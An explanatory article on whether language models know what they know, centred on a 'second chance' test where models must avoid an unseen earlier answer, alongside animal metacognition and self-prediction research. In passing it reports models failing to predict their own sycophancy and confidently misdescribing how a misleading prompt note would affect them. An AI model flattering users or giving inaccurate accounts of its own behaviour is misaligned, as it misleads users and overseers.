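# Second-chance answering: whether language models can avoid an answer they previously got wrong, and what this shows about self-knowledge

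## Two kinds of self-knowledge in a question-answering model

A second-chance task tests the self-knowledge of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An experimenter asks a model a question and records the answer. Later, they ask the same question again, tell the model that its earlier answer was wrong, and request another. In the harder form, the text given to the model does not include the earlier answer.

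Suppose a model is asked which river flows into the Caspian Sea: (A) the Danube, (B) the Volga, (C) the Don or (D) the Dnieper. It answers C, but the correct answer is B; the Don flows into the Sea of Azov. The model then receives the same question and options, and is told that its previous answer was incorrect, but not what that answer was. It succeeds if it picks any option except C, even another wrong one. To avoid C other than by luck, it has to work out that it would have answered C.

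Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, compares second-chance answering to retaking an old test without remembering one's answers, using a sheet that shows only which of them were right. A sensible test-taker notices which answer comes to mind for each question, keeps it if the old answer was right and drops it if the old answer was wrong. Ackerman's Second Chance Game puts models in this position to test whether they know *what* they know, which is different from knowing *that* they know. Knowing *that* one knows is a judgement about the chance of success, such as "I can answer this", and a person can make it before any answer comes to mind. Knowing *what* one knows is about the content of the answer, as in "My answer would be C", and this can be accurate even when C is a wild guess.

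### The word on the tip of the tongue

People often feel they know something without being able to recall it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person feels sure of knowing a word and expects to recall it at any moment. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe how one of them sat across the aisle from a famous actor on a plane. The psychologist could list the actor's films, and even name a character from one of them, but recalled the name Duvall only after staring awkwardly for a while. Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, reports that people have such states about once a week and recall the word roughly half the time.

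Roger Brown and David McNeill studied the tip-of-the-tongue state experimentally in 1966. They read definitions of rare words to 56 participants and asked those who could not produce the word whether they felt on the verge of it. The researchers had already observed the state in themselves. One of them, trying to remember that a street was called Cornish, thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord, and recognised that each was wrong. A person in this state can therefore reject wrong candidates without being able to produce the right one.

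The tip-of-the-tongue feeling carries some information. Rousseau and Kashur (2021), in *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*, asked students 80 general-knowledge questions and then gave them a multiple-choice test on the same questions. Students who worked alone picked the right option 91% of the time after a tip-of-the-tongue state, and 74% of the time after other failures to recall. But the feeling also responds to things that have little to do with memory. Students in groups of four had more than twice as many of these states as students working alone, but recalled no more answers. Rousseau and Kashur suspect that people expect a group to find a word more easily than one person would, and that this expectation contributes to the feeling that they are about to recall it.

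People can judge fairly accurately whether they will be able to recall an answer, and they can do so in less time than it takes to recall it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, give the example of quiz shows such as *Jeopardy*, where contestants have to signal quickly that they can answer.

Ackerman draws the analogy with language models, suggesting that a model might be able to tell that it is likely to get a question right without being aware of which answer it will give. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a person with a word on the tip of the tongue has no answer to give, whereas a model facing four options will normally produce a letter. The model may, however, lack a way to use that letter before producing it.

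### How a model picks a letter

A language model produces text in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the instructions call for a single letter, nearly all the probability usually falls on A, B, C and D. The software that runs the model then chooses a token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so an option with probability 0.25 comes out in about a quarter of runs.

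For the river question, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to C (the Don), 0.25 to B (the Volga), and 0.125 each to A and D. The Volga is then its second choice, and the obvious answer if something rules out the Don.

Entropy puts a single number on how spread out the probabilities are. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

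H = −(p_A log₂ p_A + p_B log₂ p_B + p_C log₂ p_C + p_D log₂ p_D)

In the example, this comes to 0.125 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.125 × 3, or 1.75 bits. With four options, the value can range from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 2, when all four are equally likely.

| State of the model | A: Danube | B: Volga | C: Don | D: Dnieper | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
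| Leaning towards C | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| Leaning towards B | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| No preference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The two middle rows have the same entropy but different answers. Entropy depends on the set of probabilities, not on which letter has which. So even if a model had an internal signal that tracked its entropy perfectly, that signal would justify "I am unsure about this one" but not "I would say C".

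Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its rate of success, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. If a model that gets half its questions right assigns 0.5 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers are right. If the same model assigns 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones, its confidence separates them perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated.

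Ackerman counts calibration as a rudimentary, implicit kind of self-knowledge. It is implicit in that the researcher, rather than the model, reads off the probabilities and compares them with an answer key. The model cannot use these probabilities while choosing a token, because the last step of the computation produces them. Ackerman thinks it plausible that the model has access to something earlier in the computation that rises and falls with them.

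The model also cannot look up what it answered last time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. Each request starts afresh from the text sent with it. Chat products seem to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with every new one, and products with a longer memory typically insert stored notes similarly. If the experimenter leaves the earlier answer out of the text, the model has no record of it.

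The model still has the weights that produced its earlier answer, and given the same question, they will tend to favour the same letter again. This makes a second-chance task possible, because the model could in principle reconstruct its earlier answer, but also hard, because the letter it must avoid is the one it is most likely to give. The reconstruction may also go wrong, because a few different words around the question can shift the probabilities, and when two options are almost equally likely, a small shift can change which one ranks higher.

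### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call this ability metacognition. Nelson and Narens divide it into an object level, where ordinary mental work takes place, and a meta-level, which contains a model of that work. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the object level. In control, it starts, continues, changes or stops activity there. Control provides no information by itself, so a system also needs monitoring to steer itself sensibly. Monitoring can exist without control, as when a system can observe its own work but not change it.

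On the second-chance question about rivers, monitoring would mean detecting that the model is about to answer C, and control would mean giving a different answer. If either fails, the model answers C again, and an observer cannot tell from that answer alone whether the model lacked this information or had it and did not act on it.

Work on language models often uses the word "metacognition" more loosely. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition and note that the word frequently refers only to a model reflecting on its output and revising it. A model that rereads its own paragraph and corrects an error is working on text, much as it would with anyone else's paragraph. Monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense requires information that comes from the model's own processing.

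### Why not simply ask the model?

The easiest test would be to ask the model how sure it is, or what it would have answered. Ackerman objects that language models' reports about themselves are unusually unreliable. Their training data contain much of what people have written, including a great deal about doubt, memory and inner life, and their training rewards plausible and pleasing replies. A model can therefore produce convincing introspection by drawing on what people have written about their own minds, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

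Psychologists faced a milder version of this problem with people and kept using self-reports. Nelson and Narens treat a person as an imperfect instrument for measuring his or her own mind. They compare introspection to a telescope, which early astronomers took at face value but which a student of optics examines to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts. Research on tip-of-the-tongue states works this way. As Cleary and Schwartz point out, only the person having the experience can report it, but researchers can check the report against a later memory test.

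A check of this kind provides less evidence of self-knowledge in a language model. If the model reports that it is unsure about a question on an obscure river and then answers incorrectly, the report was accurate. But the report may not have come from self-monitoring, because the model could have learned from its training data that people tend to be unsure about obscure rivers. To show self-knowledge, a test must separate information about the model's own state from information about the question.

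### Tests for subjects that cannot report

Researchers who study animals have had to do without reports, and their best-known method gives the animal a way to decline. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the first such study, which Smith and others published in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin named Natua heard a tone and had to press one response if it was exactly 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third response let him skip the trial and go on to an easy one. Natua skipped most often at around 2,085 hertz, very close to the point where he could no longer tell the tones apart. On those trials he also swam slowly and waggled his head.

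For years critics argued that the dolphin need not have been monitoring anything. Tones near the threshold had brought him many errors and few rewards, so he could have learned to avoid them as an animal learns to avoid a food that made it ill. Smith and colleagues, defending their own experiment, reply that an animal can hardly learn to avoid a particular tone if it cannot tell that tone from its neighbours. Stronger evidence comes from a 2001 study by Robert Hampton, which they also describe. Hampton's macaques had to remember an image over a delay, then decide whether to take the memory test with nothing in view that could prompt the choice. On some trials Hampton showed no image at the start. The delay was the same, but the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the test far more often.

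*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) shows how a full design works. Six monkeys each saw five images in a row and then had to say which of two had come first. On two-thirds of trials, a monkey could take the test or decline it. A correct answer earned two food pellets, an error led to a time-out, and declining always earned one pellet. On the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys declined more often when the two images had appeared close together, which made the test harder, and they were more accurate on tests they chose than on those they were forced to take. Templer and colleagues also checked whether the monkeys were reacting to their own slowness, which an onlooker could see too. Slowness could not explain the pattern, because response times did not vary with the distance between the images,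 while declining did.

Years of such controls have persuaded most researchers that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes, though the evidence on capuchin monkeys is still unclear (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*). Subias, Katsu and Yamada also describe an objection that better controls do not remove: being in a state is different from knowing that one is in it. An uncertain monkey may feel something like anxiety and avoid the test because of that feeling, without representing itself as uncertain.

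These tests are useful for studying language models because the model has to act on its uncertainty, not just describe it fluently. Ackerman's Delegate Game is one such opt-out test, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. But an opt-out can only show whether the subject expects to succeed. When a monkey declines to say which of two images came first, the experimenter doesn't learn which one it would have chosen. For the Second Chance Game, Ackerman drew on a different line of animal research, in which an animal picks out a tool or stores food for a future need. To do this, the animal has to anticipate what it will do later and change what it does now.

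## How the second-chance task works and what models scored

The Second Chance Game starts with a baseline test, which records each model's answers to a set of questions, and then repeats the questions. Ackerman published the work in September 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### The baseline test

The questions come from two existing collections. Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning. Another 500 were drawn at random from SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions on a wide range of topics. Many of these are obscure, such as when the video game Terraria received the update that added sawmills.

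GPQA and SimpleQA differ in both the kind of knowledge they require and the form of the answer, so either difference could explain any gap between models' scores on the two. Ackerman therefore made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, for which Claude Opus 4 wrote plausible wrong options.

| Type of question | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA (original) | GPSA (converted) |
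| Facts | SimpleMC (converted) | SimpleQA (original) |

Marking the multiple-choice answers only requires checking a letter. For the short answers, Ackerman's software first looked for an exact match with the reference answer. If it found none, three language models, none from the developer of the model being tested, judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. Ackerman accepted their verdict if they agreed and otherwise dropped the question.

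The questions were difficult but not impossible. Average scores ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice, where guessing would give 25%, and from 9% to 42% on short answers. This difficulty suits the task, since a model that got everything right would have no wrong answers to reconsider.

Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The oldest, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, GPT-5, from August 2025. Most of them answered without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5 ran in its non-thinking mode, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash Lite ran both with and without thinking. The mode matters because a model that can write before it answers could write down its first answer and then choose another, while a model whose first token must be the answer has to generate the first answer, reject it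 and choose another within the computation that produces that token.

The game also needs a definite "earlier answer" for the model to avoid. At temperature 1, though, a model's answer can vary from run to run. Ackerman wanted the answer that each model favours most, and the way to get it depended on what the developers make available:

- Some models return their token probabilities. Ackerman ran these at temperature 1 on the multiple-choice questions and recorded the option with the highest probability.
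- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku do not return probabilities. Ackerman put each multiple-choice question to them repeatedly at temperature 1 and recorded the most common answer.
- GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 do not return probabilities either, and Ackerman ran these larger models at temperature 0.

All the short answers came from runs at temperature 0.

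### The repeat question

In the second round, the model receives the question again in a mock history of the earlier exchange, with a gap where its answer would be. Ackerman then sends the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The model gets this message even when its baseline answer was right, so some of the feedback is false.

Any answer other than the baseline answer counts as a success, even if the model replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one. The change rate is therefore the share of repeat questions on which the model avoids its old answer, whether or not the new answer is better.

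Multiple-choice letters are trivial to compare. Short answers are harder, because "May 16, 2011" and "16 May 2011" are different strings but the same answer. In an interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman used only the two multiple-choice sets for the game because success on them is easier to evaluate.

### Answers that change by themselves

A model's second answer may differ from its first for reasons other than avoidance. The repeated question appears in a different text, and that alone can change the answer when two options, such as the Don and the Volga, are almost equally likely.

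A model can give different answers to identical text, even at temperature 0. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that this setting makes the choice of token deterministic in theory. In practice, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports, hardware effects such as those from parallel calculations on a graphics processor can still change the output.

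These accidental changes are common. In the Delegate Game, where nothing tells a model to reconsider, models departed from their baseline answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, and weaker models were less consistent than stronger ones. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to answer a second time after receiving advice. When the models could not see their first answer, they changed it 33.2% of the time, averaged across the kinds of advice. Some of those changes must have come from the advice rather than drift, but the result still shows that a model may readily change an answer it cannot see.

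A model could therefore change 30% of its answers in the Second Chance Game even if it isn't avoiding the old ones. To measure how often answers change anyway, Ackerman runs every model through a neutral control. The model sees the same question, again without its earlier answer, but the message reads, "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." Ackerman also removes a line about the previous and new answers from the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. In this control, the model has no reason to avoid its old answer, so any changes come from the new wording or chance.

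### Normalised lift

The score for each model compares its change rate in the game with its own change rate in the neutral control:

normalised lift = (game change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

The numerator is the rise in the change rate. The denominator is the largest possible rise, since a model that always avoided its old answer would have a game change rate of 100%.

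In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and changes 20 of its answers in the neutral control, so it repeats the other 80. In the game, it changes 50. Telling the model it was wrong has therefore produced 30 extra changes out of a possible 80, a normalised lift of 30/80, or 0.375. The table gives more invented cases.

| Neutral change rate | Game change rate | Rise | Normalised lift |
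|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | −10 points | −0.125 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points | 0.375 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.375 |
| 20% | 100% | 80 points | 1 |

The model with a neutral change rate of 60% has only 40 points of room to improve, so a 15-point rise gives it the same score as a 30-point rise gives the steadier model. Without this adjustment, models with unstable answers would look worse merely because they had less room to improve. A negative score means that a model repeated its old answer more often after being told it was wrong.

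A score of 1 is a slightly unfair ideal, because a model can know its current preferences perfectly and still score lower. Suppose the new wording has moved the river model's preference from the Don to the Volga. If the model correctly detects that it is about to say the Volga, it will reject that answer and may fall back on the Don, its baseline answer, which counts as a failure. If this happened on all 20 questions whose answers drift in the invented example, a model with perfect knowledge of its current preferences would change 80 answers out of 100 and score 0.75. To score 1, it would have to reconstruct what it preferred under the original wording.

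### What the models scored

Many models changed their answers significantly more often in the game than in the neutral control, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The table lists Ackerman's results on the multiple-choice sets, in order of model age, for the twelve model versions that were later analyzed in more detail. Thinking and non-thinking modes count as separate versions.

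| Model | Date of version | Significant lift on GPQA | Significant lift on SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No | No |
| GPT-4o Mini | July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek Chat (V3) | December 2024 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Mid-2025 | Yes | Yes |
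| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | Mid-2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, thinking | Mid-2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, non-thinking | Mid-2025 | Yes | No |
| Qwen 3 | July 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the twelve models show a lift on both multiple-choice sets, and only Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest, shows none on either. Across all the models and question sets, Ackerman finds that newer and larger models succeed more often, but the pattern is loose. GPT-4o Mini, a small model from mid-2024, shows a lift on both multiple-choice sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without thinking, which is a year newer, shows a lift on only one. Ackerman suspects that post-training also affects the results. In this later stage of training, developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and each developer does it differently.

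The lifts are mostly small. Even the best models reached only about half the lift that perfect self-prediction would produce. For a model with a neutral change rate of 20%, a lift of one half would mean changing 60 answers in 100 and repeating the other 40 right after being told they were wrong. In the interim report, which covered fewer models, all run at temperature 0, Ackerman put the best lift at only a quarter.

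Ackerman finds this shortfall puzzling if the models can work out their earlier answers. A person who could do so would repeat an answer only if unsure which one they had given. Even then, they would pick the old answer by chance one time in four, and so would change 75% of the time. All the models changed their answers much less often than that. Drift in the models' preferences, as in the case of the Don and the Volga, could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

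A high score doesn't by itself prove self-knowledge, because a program that picked letters at random would change its answer 75% of the time, more often than any of these models. The lift shows that the message changes what a model does, but it doesn't show how. Ackerman ran separate tests to distinguish self-prediction from simpler strategies such as guessing.

In the published paper, models were more likely to change an answer when their baseline entropy was high, meaning they had been unsure at first. In the interim report, Ackerman had found the opposite in the few models whose probabilities were available. The later finding fits the idea that weakly held answers are easier to change. It fits less well with the idea that models identify their old answer and reject it, because the old answer should be easiest to identify when the model was sure of it.

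### Question type and format

Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.09) or between multiple choice and short answers (P = 0.26). The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if none existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Since 0.09 is close to that threshold, a modest difference between factual and reasoning questions may well exist. The interim report also had somewhat higher change rates on factual questions, but that difference wasn't significant either.

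Although the averages for the two formats are similar, an individual model can do better in one than the other. Grok 3 raised its change rate on both multiple-choice sets but not at all on the two short-answer sets. Multiple choice might be easier because the model can choose another of the four listed options, whereas with a short answer it has to come up with the alternative itself. If listing the options helps models in general, the effect was too small or too uneven for this experiment to detect.

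### A milder prompt

The message in the main experiment includes a statement that the answer was wrong and an instruction to give a different one. The neutral message has neither, so an improvement could come from the statement, the instruction or both. Ackerman also tried a version that keeps the statement but softens the instruction.

| Version | Message to the model |
|---|---|
| Strong | "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." |
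| Milder | "Your answer was incorrect. Choose again" |
| Neutral control | "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." |

For the milder version, Ackerman also deleted the first line of the system prompt. Averaged over the models in the interim report, the change rate was higher with the strong prompt than with the milder one, by 3.0 percentage points on GPQA (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.3) and 4.4 points on SimpleMC (1.3 to 7.5). The published paper makes the same comparison, and the milder wording again lowered change rates overall but left the pattern across models largely unchanged.

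Ackerman takes the gap as a sign that the models are acting strategically, since they change their answers more when the instructions press them harder to change. This is weak evidence, because firmer instructions might raise the change rate simply by making a model's choices more erratic. The small size of the gap is perhaps more informative, because a few points cannot account for the largest lifts. The models with the highest scores were therefore probably not just reacting to the words "a different answer".

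### No replication on newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Second Chance Game on models released in 2026. All the scores above are for models released between early 2024 and August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If newer models have continued to do better on this task, current ones would score higher, but that is a guess. Work published in 2026 studies closely related questions but doesn't repeat the experiment.

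*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), the study most similar in aim and by the same researcher, tested 28 models on a game in which characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. In the part on self-knowledge, the model's own character must name what a container holds. If the character left the room while others stayed behind, its information may be out of date, and the model should give up half a point to ask a teammate. If the character saw the last object go in, the model should pass. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than the 50% expected by chance, and newer models did no better than older ones. With reasoning, several recent models matched the ten human participants.

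That result gives some reason to doubt that single-step self-prediction improves automatically as models get stronger. But in the container game, the story contains every fact the model needs to track what a character called "you" has seen. The Second Chance Game instead depends on the model's own inclination to say C, which appears nowhere in the text.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a benchmark about the model's own answers. In one task, the model predicts whether a certain edit to a prompt would change its answer, and the prediction is checked against its answers to the original and edited prompts. However, the model doesn't have to act on its prediction by withholding an answer.

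Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, studied how small models respond to failure in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. One condition resembles a second-chance task with a hidden answer. The model was told that its first attempt had failed and why, for instance because the chosen column was already full, but not what the move was. The models largely kept their original preferences. However, they were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion weights. In the main experiment, Gumaan had also constructed most of the failed moves by altering correct ones, so a model could not have identified those moves by working out what it would have played.

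## Predicting one's own answer without giving it

A model's score in the Second Chance Game depends on whether it can predict its earlier answer, but also on whether it treats the message as true and chooses another option. Other researchers have asked models only for the prediction, with questions such as "What would you say if someone asked you which river flows into the Caspian Sea?"

### What would you say if asked?

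Language models did poorly in an early test of whether they could predict their own output. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models the start of a Wikipedia passage or an everyday conversation and recorded how each model continued it. They then asked each model which of five options it would have produced. The options were the model's own continuation, three continuations from other models and the text that really followed, so guessing would score 20%. The three smaller models did no better than guessing. The largest, davinci-003, scored between 26% and 37%, depending on the kind of text and the number of words. GPT-4 scored 59.9% on conversations but only 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia.

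Even the 59.9% may not reflect self-prediction. Three of the four rival continuations came from much weaker models, so GPT-4 could have scored well by picking the most fluent option. It could also see its own continuation among the options, whereas a model in a second-chance task with a hidden answer can't see what it wrote.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models for a property of the answer they would give, instead of the answer itself. In the river example, this might be the answer's third letter. A model that would say "Don" should reply "n", even though the correct river, the Volga, has an "l" there. The models had to respond without writing out any reasoning. They were poor at this until the researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on examples of the task.

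A model trained to predict its own behaviour may improve without drawing on anything internal, because the training examples record that behaviour and any capable model could learn from them. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a different model on the same examples. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, so greater capability cannot explain Llama's higher accuracy. Fine-tuned models also still predicted their own behaviour accurately after the researchers deliberately changed it with more training.

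Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the answer they would give and working out its third letter within the same computation. This seems to work only for short and simple cases. The models failed on longer outputs and failed to predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe.

Such a simulation might involve very little self-knowledge. A sceptical commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about this work, suggests that the fine-tuned models have just learned to read the hypothetical as a rephrased question. "What would be the third letter of your answer?" becomes "What is the third letter of the river that flows into the Caspian Sea?", which a model can answer without knowing anything about itself. One of the researchers argues that getting this right consistently,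 on questions where models' answers differ, already suggests a minimal form of introspection.

A second-chance task requires slightly more than the rephrased question does. A model can arrive at "Don" by silently answering the question, but it then has to treat "Don" as its own earlier answer, which it was told was wrong. The models in the Second Chance Game also had no special training for the task. Binder's experiments make it plausible that a model can use an answer it has not written down, but they don't show how often a model without special training does so.

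### Predicting later words and later verdicts

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without fine-tuning them for self-prediction. In one task, they gave a model a creative-writing prompt and asked it to name a particular word of its reply, such as the third, without writing the reply. The ten models got between 38% and 60% right, and Llama 3.3 70B did best. These figures are hard to judge, because a common word such as "the" is often a safe guess. Also, a model asked for the first word can simply start its reply instead of predicting it.

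A more demanding task used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, that the researchers had selected because other models disagreed about them. They obtained three pairs of probabilities for the two actions:

- the model's verdict after it had reasoned step by step in writing
- its immediate verdict, without reasoning
- its prediction, again without reasoning, of the verdict it would reach if it did reason.

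If the prediction is closer to the reasoned verdict than the immediate verdict is, the model has apparently foreseen part of the effect of reasoning it has not done. To measure closeness, Naphade and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a reasoned verdict p and another verdict q, it is

D = p_A log₂(p_A / q_A) + p_B log₂(p_B / q_B)

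Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning, 0.5 when it answers immediately, and 0.7 in its prediction. The divergence from the reasoned verdict is about 0.28 bits for the immediate verdict and 0.04 bits for the prediction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned verdicts than the immediate verdicts were.

This is probably the best evidence here that a current type of model can silently anticipate its own conclusion, though greater caution could also explain the result. The divergence measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If asking for a forecast makes a model give a probability of 0.6 where it would otherwise have given 0.95, its average divergence can fall even though it has not anticipated its conclusion.

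Naphade and colleagues also had the models predict one another. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (P = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the behaviour they were predicting, so this was an easier test to pass than the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o.

Another experiment suggests where the ability might come from. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its replies to certain prompts. Afterwards the model was better at saying which word it would use, although it had never been trained to answer that question. Apparently, once the model has learned to associate a prompt with a word, it can use that association both to reply and to answer questions about its reply. This fits the sceptic's account of rephrased questions quite well.

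### Predicting the effect of an edit

Zeng, Assis and Wang's benchmark, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, consists mostly of questions that a model cannot answer by silently producing a reply and noting a property of that reply. The researchers tested 18 models on nine tasks, using school mathematics problems, programming exercises, potentially harmful requests and questions designed to reveal social bias. For each task, they compared what a model predicted it would do with what it did.

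| What the model has to predict | Form of its answer | Dummy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an edit to the prompt will change its answer | Yes or no | Always gives the most common answer |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | A, B or C | Always gives the most common answer |
| Which part of the prompt affects its answer most | A, B or C | Always gives the most common answer |
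| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Probability | Always gives the average |
| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability | Always gives the average |
| How confident it said it was when it answered before | Probability | Always gives the average |
| How often its output will have some feature, such as a loop | Probability | Always gives the average |
| Its full output | Free text | Scores zero |
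| An edit that would change its answer | Free text | Scores zero |

The dummy predictor in the last column is a simple rule that ignores the question in hand. Zeng and colleagues subtract its score from the model's:

skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

Without this correction, models that rarely change their answers would score too high. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, but that strategy has a skill of zero. Even a perfect predictor would have a skill close to 1 only where the dummy does very badly.

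DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill, at 0.147. This probably overstates how well models predict themselves, because on the two free-text tasks the dummy scores zero and any resemblance between the predicted and actual output counts as skill. Stronger models were not reliably better. Some small and mid-sized models showed more skill than several leading ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answers.

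In one simple arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added the note "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb." With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When the researchers asked whether the note would change their answers, both models predicted that it would not, because they would calculate Alex's weight from the stated relationship.

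Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason and was right, switching to 622 in only three of ten runs. The three models behaved differently but gave nearly identical accounts of what they would do. They seem to have described how a careful solver ought to treat a misleading note, which happened to match what Opus did. Opus made a similar mistake itself on a programming exercise. It gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, explaining that max() was the usual choice for this problem. Only one of its five solutions called any function on the list.

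Some of the prompts also included the model's original answer. For six leading models, accuracy on the yes-or-no question about edits was 76.4% when all prompts included that answer and 75.6% when only some did. The models' errors therefore came from mispredicting how they would respond to something new, rather than from lacking their original answer.

An additional task comes very close to what a second-chance task requires. Zeng and colleagues asked seven open-weight models for their second most likely answer to a multiple-choice question and for the gap in probability between their top two answers. Including this task lowered every model's overall average, by 0.008 to 0.040. The task makes up a tenth of the new average, so a fall of 0.040 implies that the model's skill on it was 0.4 lower than its average on the other nine. Since no model averaged above 0.147, at least one did worse than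 the dummy predictor. The published averages do not separate the second choice from the gap, so predicting the gap may have caused most of the fall. A model that cannot name its second choice in advance could also still give it once its first choice is ruled out.

Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict themselves better using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They rewarded accurate self-predictions. Average skill rose in all three models trained on the full mixture of tasks: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Training on one task often helped with others too, though unevenly.

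The researchers do not conclude that the models learned to introspect. When they repeated the comparison between a model and an outsider, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Between Qwen and GPT-OSS, self-prediction had an advantage on one task, estimating how likely an edit was to change the answer. Overall, success seemed to depend at least as much on general ability as on whose behaviour was being predicted. A model can apparently improve by learning how language models react to edits and applying that to itself, without having any information that an outsider lacks.

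### What an outsider could predict

These comparisons rest on the idea of privileged access, meaning that a system has information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process should count as introspection only if it involves such access. They define introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

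Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who require only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the reading. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but they learned of it from a thermometer that anyone in the room could have read.

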